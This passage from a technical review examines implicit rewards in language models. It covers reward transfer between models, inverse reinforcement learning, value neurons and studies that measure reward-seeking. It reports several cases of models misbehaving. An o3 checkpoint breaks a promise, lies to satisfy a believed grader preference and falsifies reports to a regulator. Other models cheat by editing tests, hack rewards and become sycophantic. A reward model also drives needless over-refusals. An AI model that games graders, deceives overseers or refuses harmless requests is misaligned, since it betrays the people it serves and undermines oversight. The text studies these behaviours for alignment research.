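| True and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Toxic outputs (lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The method closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base and chat models across five measures, and 91% for a 13-billion-parameter model. It worked less well for code. On one set of Python problems, the small code model scored 53.6% alone, while the 70B base model scored 50.6% with the small model's logit difference added.

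These results show that changes in behavior can carry over between models, but not that a reward caused the changes. The small code model had simply trained on more code. In two of the three model families that Mitchell and colleagues tested, the chat models had learned by imitating conversations. They note that the formula applies to any fine-tuned model, whether or not it was trained on a reward.

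Both methods also normalize one token at a time instead of over whole responses. A token's log ratio measures its advantage if the small model writes the rest of the response, but the large model may continue differently. In the earlier two-token example, starting with *a* leads to a higher reward only if another *a* follows. With a uniform reference, the small model learns to start with *a* 61% of the time. If the large base model also starts with either token equally often, but follows *a* with another *a* only 5% of the time, the whole-response formula gives a 33% probability of starting with *a*, while the token-by-token version still gives 61%.

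### From steering to training

Later work removed some practical limits. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combined models at the level of bytes, and the resulting Llama 3.1 model beat both its base model and the small tuned model. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) trained an explicit reward from the start so that developers could reuse it with other pretrained models. *RAST* (2025) transferred logit changes from small models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and found that transfer worked better when the changes in models of different sizes pointed in similar directions. If a log ratio helps only similar models, it may reflect properties of those models as much as a reward.

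In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the log ratio to train other models. Their teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 28.5% on the AIME 2024 math competition before reinforcement learning and 51.3% after it. They rewarded each token a student wrote according to how much reinforcement learning had raised or lowered that token's probability in the teacher, and penalized the student for moving away from its own starting point. A 7-billion-parameter student improved from 56.7% to 63.1%, and a stronger 4-billion-parameter student from 72.5% to 77.6%. When the 7-billion-parameter student instead learned to imitate the finished teacher, its score fell to roughly 50%.

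This contrast is good evidence that the log ratio separates what training changed from the small model's general limitations, but weaker evidence that the log ratio equals the original reward. If the teacher were optimal for a reward of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, the log ratio of a complete solution could take only two values for each problem. A student can improve even if the log ratio is far from this two-value pattern.

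The scale of the reward is also a problem. Feng and colleagues point out that the $\beta$ behind the log ratio can't be determined from the two teacher models, so a penalty set in advance is unlikely to suit every teacher and student. They therefore adjust the student's penalty during training. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposed multiplying the log ratio to push a student past its teacher, and *D²-OPD* (2026) notes that the log ratio's scale, as well as the multiplier, affects how far the target moves. As with any reward, doubling the log ratio has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

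If the log ratio matched the true reward and sampling were exact, a larger multiplier could never lower the average reward. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) transferred log ratios between image generators using a range of multipliers. As the multiplier increased, five quality metrics rose and then fell, while a score for legible text leveled off. Either the log ratios stopped matching these metrics on unusual images, or the approximate sampling became too inaccurate. Either way, good results at a moderate multiplier don't show that the reward stays reliable under stronger optimization.

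### Recovering a toxicity reward

An auditor without access to the model's probabilities can use inverse reinforcement learning. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tested this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to recover that reward. The recovered reward was a linear function of a language model's hidden state, fitted to score non-toxic texts above toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for errors.

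The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the small model and 89% for the large one, slightly better than the true reward. This is odd for a reconstruction, because a faithful copy would repeat the true reward's mistakes. On 500 comments held out from training, the large model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward only 72% of the time. One failed reconstruction labeled every comment non-toxic and still agreed 64% of the time. The small model's recovered reward identified only half of the toxic held-out comments, so its accuracy on the whole held-out set was about 75%.

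The training data may explain this. Joselowitz and colleagues drew pairs from 1,500 comments in a public dataset with toxicity labels, and say they aimed to learn from "perfect demonstrations". If the labels determined which texts counted as the trained model's behavior, the method was training a new toxicity classifier instead of recovering the old one. The 410-million-parameter model's own behavior could hardly have provided such a clear signal, since RLHF had reduced its rate of toxic outputs only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

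They also tried to recover a reward from an RLHF run that had barely changed toxicity. For the small model, the recovered reward was no better than guessing, and training on it raised toxic outputs from 12.4% to 16.5%. Training on the successful reconstruction lowered them to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the true reward. Reconstruction can only use the change in behavior that training produced, so a run that changed very little provides almost no evidence about the reward.

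### A distribution over rewards

In a single fit, Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards that classified about equally well but gave texts scores of very different sizes. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They trained several models with up to 8 billion parameters against a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the model before training and one from the model after training. The reward of a continuation $o$ is $\theta^\top \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is an average of a language model's hidden states. They started with a normal distribution over the weights $\theta$ and updated it with the Bradley-Terry model, treating the trained model's continuation as the preferred one.

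The average reward ranked the trained model's continuation higher in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. When a helpfulness model replaced the toxicity classifier as the true reward, the figure was about 73% for both. This accuracy measures how well the reward distinguishes two models' outputs. Even the true reward would score below 100%, because an untrained model often writes harmless text too. Testing whether the recovered reward tracks toxicity is more direct. It scored a random non-toxic text higher than a random toxic one 83.2% of the time for the 1B model and 91.6% for the 8B model.

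Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds, and the distribution narrowed with each one, which they interpret as less ambiguity about the reward. But as they acknowledge, a distribution can narrow around the wrong reward if no linear function of these features matches the true one. They also fix the scale of the reward in advance, so more data can't reveal $\beta$. Five rounds narrowed the distribution much more than a single round did, but pairwise accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.2%.

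The uncertainty estimates could still help an auditor. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward separated the affected outputs from normal ones much better than the toxicity classifier did. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and an output's distance from the training data. This is less impressive than it looks, because the variance of a linear reward with features $\phi$ and weight covariance $\Sigma$ is $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$, which is already a kind of squared distance in feature space.

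### Why a contrastive loss cancels Z

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, replace the linear reward with a separate network of 98 million parameters. For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model $\pi$ and four from the baseline $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, shuffle them, and train the network to pick out the trained model's response. If response $i$ came from the trained model and the others from the baseline, the probability of the whole set is

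$$\pi(y_i) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j) = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{Z} \prod_{j} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)$$

The equality holds because $\pi(y_i)$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)\, e^{r(y_i)/\beta}/Z$, so the missing baseline probability completes the product. Both $Z$ and the product are now the same for every $i$. When we compare the possible values of $i$, they cancel:

$$P(i \mid y_0, \dots, y_K) = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}$$

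Suppose the set contains A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$. The probability that C came from the trained model is 66.5%, although C is rare under the baseline. Multiplying out the probabilities from the earlier table gives the same figure.

With one baseline response instead of four, this becomes the Bradley-Terry loss. The cancellation requires samples from the baseline model. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards for reasoning steps from expert solutions without such a baseline, so it has to estimate $Z$ from samples of the policy being trained.

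With unlimited data, the *IR³* network would output the log ratio of the two models plus a constant for each prompt. Any difference between the log ratio and the true reward therefore carries over to the network's output. The network has two advantages. It needs only samples, and it scores a response from hidden states instead of the probabilities of individual tokens, which may help when the wording changes.

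Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against five known reward models and compared each reconstruction with the original.

| Measure | Range over the five reward models |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true reward | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Agreement on which of two responses is better | 83.8% to 87.8% |
| Overlap between their top 10% of responses | 88.9% to 93.2% |

Of the three studies, this one makes the most direct comparison, and its results are strong. (The introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest correlation, but it is the highest.) However, the paper doesn't state whether the prompts were new to the network. If the correlations pool responses to different prompts, they also depend on a constant for each prompt that the loss leaves undetermined. Correlations within each prompt would avoid this problem.

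### Finding and editing reward-hacking features

Because the network's final layer is linear, Beigi and colleagues can split its score into contributions from individual features. They get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. To find the features behind reward hacking, they collect 100 to 500 responses that score highly for bad reasons and flag any feature whose contribution to the reward on those responses is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if a feature normally adds 0.1 to the reward with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 on hacked responses, it is three standard deviations above normal and gets flagged.

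The method found 22 features for a reward model that favored long answers, including ones for padding and for repeating earlier points. It found 19 for a reward model that encouraged too many refusals, including stock refusals and hedging. The method relies on examples labeled to show which responses are bad, though Beigi and colleagues write that they didn't specify what it should look for. They acknowledge that relying on these labels makes the method less useful for kinds of hacking nobody has anticipated.

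They then trained the model again with a reward that penalized the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The best competing method reduced unnecessary refusals to 14.5%. This shows that editing the reconstructed reward can improve a model, but the method used examples of hacked responses, which general methods such as a stronger KL penalty don't use. A reward network could help in this way without accurately copying the original reward.

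### Is retraining a real test?

All three studies also trained a new policy on the recovered reward and compared it with the original, which can expose failures that accuracy doesn't measure. When Bou and colleagues used the reward from their first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the text was coherent, and toxicity on held-out prompts fell about as much as with the true reward.

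Beigi and colleagues compared several ways of reproducing a trained model's behavior, starting from the same baseline.

| Policy | True reward | KL divergence from the trained model | Win rate against the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 0.046 | 18.2% |
| Supervised imitation | 3.78 | 0.044 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 0.024 | 48.1% |
| DPO, preferring the trained model's responses | 4.52 | 0.018 | 49.6% |
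| Trained model | 4.55 | 0 | 50.0% |

The reconstructed reward recovered 94% of the gain in true reward but removed only about half of the KL divergence. DPO, which uses no separate reward network, came slightly closer on every measure. The behavior can therefore be reproduced without identifying the reward that caused it.

Retraining from the same starting model is also a partly circular test. Suppose two correct answers have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, but faulty training gives one a probability of 89% and the other 1%. At $\beta = 1$, a perfect reconstruction of the log ratio would put their rewards 4.5 apart. Optimizing it from the same reference model with the same $\beta$ would reproduce the faulty policy exactly, so the reconstruction would pass the test even though the true rewards are equal.

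A stronger test would train a policy on the reconstructed reward from a different starting model or with a different $\beta$, then compare it with a policy trained on the true reward under the same conditions. Transferring log ratios to other models changes the starting model, but higher benchmark scores don't show that the resulting policy matches one trained on the true reward. All three inverse reinforcement learning studies used a single stage of reinforcement learning and a known starting model, so they don't show how well these methods would work on an assistant trained in several stages.

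## Does an aligned model represent reward, or only behave as if it did?

A policy retrained on a reconstructed reward can closely match the original model's behavior, but the match doesn't explain why the original behaves that way. Suppose a model nearly always builds Python lists with a comprehension, a compact one-line form, instead of a for-loop. The model *fits* a reward for comprehensions if that reward would produce its output probabilities. It *tracks* reward if some signal inside the network rises and falls with the score an answer is likely to get. It *seeks* reward if it writes comprehensions because it expects them to score well, and would switch to loops if it expected loops to score better.

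The conversions between probabilities, energies and rewards show only that a model fits a reward, as every policy with positive probabilities does. Soft values appear throughout the equations, but a network can choose tokens correctly without computing or storing them. In the two-token example, subtracting 1.69 from both logits for the first token leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the log of the summed exponentials from the soft value, 2.63, to 0.94. To find out whether real networks track value, researchers have to examine their hidden states.

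### Looking for value inside the network

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for a signal that predicts whether a model will solve a problem. It defines the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model, continuing from there, ends with a correct answer. This differs from the soft value, which also depends on how many ways there are to continue. In the two-token example, once the policy has written b, its expected future reward is 0, but the soft value is 0.69.

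Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that predicts a quantity from another network's hidden states, to predict whether a language model would succeed at a task. They used temporal difference learning, which trains the probe's prediction at each token to match its prediction at the next token, and its last prediction to match the actual result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then kept only the probe inputs with the largest weights. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state predicted success about as well as all of them did. Xu and colleagues call these numbers value neurons, and also found them in smaller Qwen, Phi and Llama models, and on coding and instruction-following tasks as well as math.

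Predictions made before the model had written anything were only moderately accurate. When predictions were made at the end of the response, a correct solution usually had more than an 80% chance of scoring above an incorrect one. So the network contains information about success, but a probe can find information that the network never uses.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model uses a representation of reward by setting 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, averaged over four choices of layer.

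| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

The effect varied widely between layers. Accuracy fell to 37.0% when the researchers removed the value neurons in layer 2 and to 1.2% when they removed those in layer 5. Removing the layer 2 neurons also lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 93.0% to 52.8% and on science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Recall of facts hardly changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

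This intervention clearly changed behavior, so the neurons do something important, but it is much weaker evidence that the network uses them as estimates of value. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Setting a very large activation to zero could disrupt later layers regardless of what information it carried. The contrast between reasoning and recall may also have a simpler explanation, which is that longer answers give the damage more chances to cause an error. If the damage added a 0.5% chance of a fatal error at each token, a 200-token solution would avoid such an error 37% of the time, and a five-token answer 98% of the time.

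A better test would change the signal without otherwise impairing the model. Researchers could lower the signal halfway through a sound solution and see whether the model abandons its approach, or raise it during a hopeless one and see whether the model stops checking its work. Either result would be good reason to think the model uses the signal.

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to changes in value. They split solutions into paragraphs and estimated the value at each break by sampling continuations, much as Math-Shepherd does. If a paragraph raises the value from 0.3 to 0.8, its prediction error is 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, again from a small set of neurons, which they named dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. In one example, such a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step, and in another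 it dipped when the model made a logical mistake. When they removed value neurons from earlier layers, the later dopamine neurons no longer predicted the errors.

These errors resemble the step scores from process reward models, and Xu and colleagues used the dopamine neurons to guide a search for solutions. This seems more promising than assigning credit by the log ratio of a single token, which had almost no correlation with success in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. But the comparison is uneven, because Xu and colleagues trained their probe on whole paragraphs, and only on those that changed the value by more than 0.3.

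The positions of value neurons overlapped more than chance would predict, both across datasets and between two models trained from the same Qwen base model in different runs. This suggests that the signal comes at least partly from the base model, and that "reward" may not be the right name for it. For math problems, the reward is correctness, so a signal that predicts reward may only indicate that a problem is easy or that an argument is going well. A model could represent both of these without representing reward.

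Other work has looked for representations of the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes results that Anthropic published about its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish easily exploited environments from others, and the distinction became clearer during training. When Anthropic steered the model by shifting its hidden states away from the representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

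The steering result goes beyond correlation and is more specific than the loss of accuracy after removing value neurons, because it concerns the grader and not just success. It shows that the representation helped the model earn reward. It doesn't show that reward is what the model is after, since a model that wants to finish a task also benefits from knowing how someone will check it. (The reward-hacking features in *IR³* are no evidence either way, because they belong to a separate reward network.)

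### Does training on reward create a desire for it?

In 2022, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a model on reward gives us no reason to expect it to seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza to get the reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

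The argument rests on what reward does during training. In its simplest form, a policy gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward for a sampled response, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $R$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the parameters move so as to make the response more likely. If $R$ is 0, they move the other way by the same rule. The reward sets the size and direction of the step and then disappears. The network doesn't receive it as an input, and once training ends, nobody needs to calculate it. In Turner's image, reward chisels patterns of thought into the network, and the patterns that result may concern pizza, code or nothing much at all.

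Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known example of a trained agent with an unintended target. Researchers rewarded the agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. On these levels, an agent that just runs right, one that wants the coin and one that wants reward would all earn the same score, so the reward could not distinguish between them.

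One reply cites theorems that guarantee convergence to the optimal policy $\pi^*$. This policy favors any response with a high enough reward, including one that edits the file that stores the score, so if training reached the optimum, the policy would tamper with its reward. Turner answers that an update can only strengthen behavior that occurs. A drug cannot reinforce anything in an agent that never tries it, and an agent that foresees addiction can avoid trying it. Likewise, training cannot reinforce a response that a language model never produces.

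The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a second reply, in which the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward of several plans and carries out the best one, so that it uses reward to make decisions and not only in training. A language model is also part of such a system when a reward model ranks its answers before the user sees one, although the language model itself need not predict any reward.

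In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment, such as PPO. Critics have argued that this leaves out language models, and that their reward hacking shows they do pursue reward. The limit alone doesn't exclude language models, because PPO and GRPO are standard ways to train them. A better objection is that language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning, so a chatbot can infer that a grader probably exists and guess what it checks, while a small agent in a maze may have no way to represent one.

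Reward hacking is weak evidence for either side. A model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" may do so by habit, without representing what the grader rewards. A model that optimizes only for its score may also behave perfectly, as long as good behavior gets the best score. The dispute is also partly about wording, since the training algorithm does optimize expected reward, minus any penalty. Whether the resulting policy also does so is an open question, which we can test by changing the policy's predictions about what will be rewarded.

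### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure how much behavior changes when those beliefs change. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a model may disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code it thought the test called for.

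They instead fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat a false claim as established fact. There were about 4,600 documents for each version of the claim. The documents describe what graders or other parties prefer but never how AI models respond, so a model cannot learn the response by imitating the documents.

Samuel Marks and colleagues used synthetic documents in a related way in their 2025 study of how to audit a model for hidden objectives, which used a model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the documents gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly. Reading about a preference is different from being rewarded for satisfying it, so rewarded habits alone probably don't explain this result.

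A single belief is not enough to measure whom a model is trying to please, though. If a model learns that graders like comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. A model in early trials made a similar inference. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and complied.

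The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers feature $f$ and that, say, users prefer the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. As they put it in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users want } f)$$

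If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, however often it writes comprehensions. To compare features with different starting rates, the researchers usually calculate the gap in log odds.

The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

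A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had become much more inclined to cheat than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

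### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that served as a control.

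The gap in favor of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have simply learned the documents better, because that should have widened all the gaps. The increase was large on short Python tasks and on one set of tasks with a broken promise, but small or uncertain on two of the other main sets.

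Style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. In the new task, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then turns out to need the tool to finish its work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, and its last column gives the difference between the two rates in log odds.

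| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint lied when it believed that the grader rewarded lying and kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, in both cases against the leadership's stated wishes. The pattern was similar on a second task, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

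The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The model may already have assumed that finishing the task was what counted. The researchers also suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general, which would explain why both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than before.

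Some of the model's written reasoning fits the numbers. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any lie as a failure, concluded that an honest answer would fail the unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. In another, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. The researchers picked these transcripts for clarity, so the examples don't show how common such reasoning is.

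This is the best evidence so far that a language model can seek reward instead of merely fitting one, but it comes from a single training run. The fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complex tasks. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the evidence is about a stage on the way to an aligned model, not the assistant that users received.

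The method also doesn't show why a model wants to please its grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid further training that would change some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favor equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. For instance, if training prompts give a model permission to exploit a flawed test, a model that simply follows instructions can score as well as a reward-seeker.

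An implicit reward calculated from one copy of a model would not show whether the model writes comprehensions out of fixed habit or because it believes graders like them. The probability of every response can be the same in both kinds of model, which makes their implicit rewards identical. The difference appears only when the belief changes.

### Why do some traits spread during training?

If reward-seeking can increase during a training run that nobody designed to produce it, we need an account of how training changes traits it doesn't target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow one from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be a score for some trait of a response, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 otherwise, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the scoring rule stays fixed, the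 average level of the trait changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where the covariance is taken over the model's responses before the update. This is the Price equation without its second term, which covers changes in the trait score of a given response. That term is zero for anything we can judge from the text alone. It can matter for internal traits, because an update may change how the network represents them.

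This follows because the new average of $s$ is the old average of $\omega s$, and $\omega$ averages to one, so subtracting the old average of $s$ leaves the covariance of $\omega$ and $s$. In the three-answer example, suppose B and C flatter the user and A doesn't. Even if the reward was for accuracy alone, moving from the reference model to the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ raises flattery from 40% to 72% of answers, and the increase of 0.32 equals the covariance.

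Over a whole training stage, $\omega$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the implicit reward is $\beta \log \omega$. If a flattering answer has a positive implicit reward, then training made the answer more likely, but we can't tell from the reward whether flattery was the reason. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads without being the reason that answers with it became more likely.

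They tested the equation on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint's accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. If a model can solve 60% of the problems unaided and the hint is right 90% of the time, agreeing with the hint is the better strategy, even though agreement is not itself rewarded. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time provides no useful information.

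To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and checked how much the hint moved the model's answer. The changes they calculated from the covariance closely matched those they measured directly. They also tested an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions per prompt. Under the same reward, a trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer.

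The equation is an identity, and calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. The match mainly shows that a moderate number of samples is enough for a good estimate. The equation is still useful for auditing, because the samples reveal which responses caused a trait to spread.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, address the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a quantitative account of how training pressures make traits more or less common, and reports that experiments on several training pipelines and models confirm it. The aim is to find and remove the training pressure that produces a misaligned trait. In the arithmetic example, that would mean making the hints less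 reliable during training instead of punishing agreement afterward.

The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, even a very small initial tendency toward reward-seeking reasoning can dominate if training is varied enough.

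Training in many environments can favor reward-seeking over habits that each work in only one. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit specific to it or through reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants. Each habit starts out 10,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, and each update multiplies the strength of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.1. After 200 updates in one environment, that environment's habit is still 10,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, because every update strengthened both. If the 200 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each habit is strengthened 20 times and reward-seeking 200 times, so reward-seeking ends up about 2,800 times as strong as any one habit.

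This calculation overstates how fast reward-seeking would grow, because a strategy that a model rarely uses would rarely receive an update. The calculation also applies to any other general strategy. Working out what the user wants and doing it also helps in most environments, and this strategy would grow just as fast wherever the grader rewards what the user wants. Variety in the environments alone therefore favors general strategies over narrow ones. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over helpfulness only where the grader rewards something the user or developer didn't intend.

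### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Other research asks models directly what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) collects a model's choices across many scenarios and tests whether a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can account for them. It reports that more capable models make more coherent choices, and interprets this as a sign that value systems emerge in models without developers explicitly programming them. It proposes both studying and controlling these utilities, since adjusting outward behavior may not be enough as models become more autonomous.

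The claim that a model's choices fit a utility function can be false, unlike the claim that its policy fits some reward. If a model compares three outcomes in pairs, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a model that answers at random will produce a cycle 25% of the time. A much lower rate means that the answers are systematic, but not necessarily that they come from a value system. A model that always picked the outcome with the larger number in its description would never produce a cycle.

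*Utility Engineering* also considers a stricter condition, the expected utility property. If outcome X has a utility of 2 and Y has a utility of 0, an even chance of X or Y should have a utility of 1. The model should then choose this gamble over a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 0.5, but not over one with a utility of 1.5. A rule that only ranks outcomes gives no reason to expect these choices, so passing the test would be better evidence that the utilities carry information beyond the ranking.

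A common objection to this research is that answers to forced choices can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options, even when they are coherent within one format. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another. Each wording could yield a consistent utility function, but the two would disagree about which outcome is better. Averaging the answers gives 60%, a mild preference for X that the model shows under neither wording. A convincing study therefore has to reword its questions and test whether utilities fitted to one version predict the answers to the others.

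These utilities can differ sharply from implicit rewards, even for the same answers from the same model. If a model picks X with probability $\pi(X)$ and Y with probability $\pi(Y)$, a logistic fit gives a utility gap of $\log(\pi(X)/\pi(Y))$. To get the implicit reward gap, we subtract the reference model's log odds from this and multiply by $\beta$.

Suppose we ask an assistant whether it is better for a patient to hear an accurate diagnosis or a comforting falsehood, and it picks accuracy 95% of the time. The utility gap, which describes the finished model's choices, is 2.94. The implicit reward gap describes how preference training changed those choices, so it is zero if the reference model also picked accuracy 95% of the time. If the reference model was evenly split and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward gap is 0.29.

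A utility applies to an outcome, such as a patient learning the truth, whereas an implicit reward applies to a particular text. An assistant might endorse accuracy when asked, yet give a comforting falsehood a higher probability than the true diagnosis when talking to a frightened patient. This is mathematically possible because the two prompts are different, and a policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to each.

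A utility function fitted to a model's stated choices shows only that some of the model's behavior fits a pattern. It would be better evidence of the model's aims if it also predicted the model's actions in tasks that never mention the choice, and if changing the utilities changed those actions.
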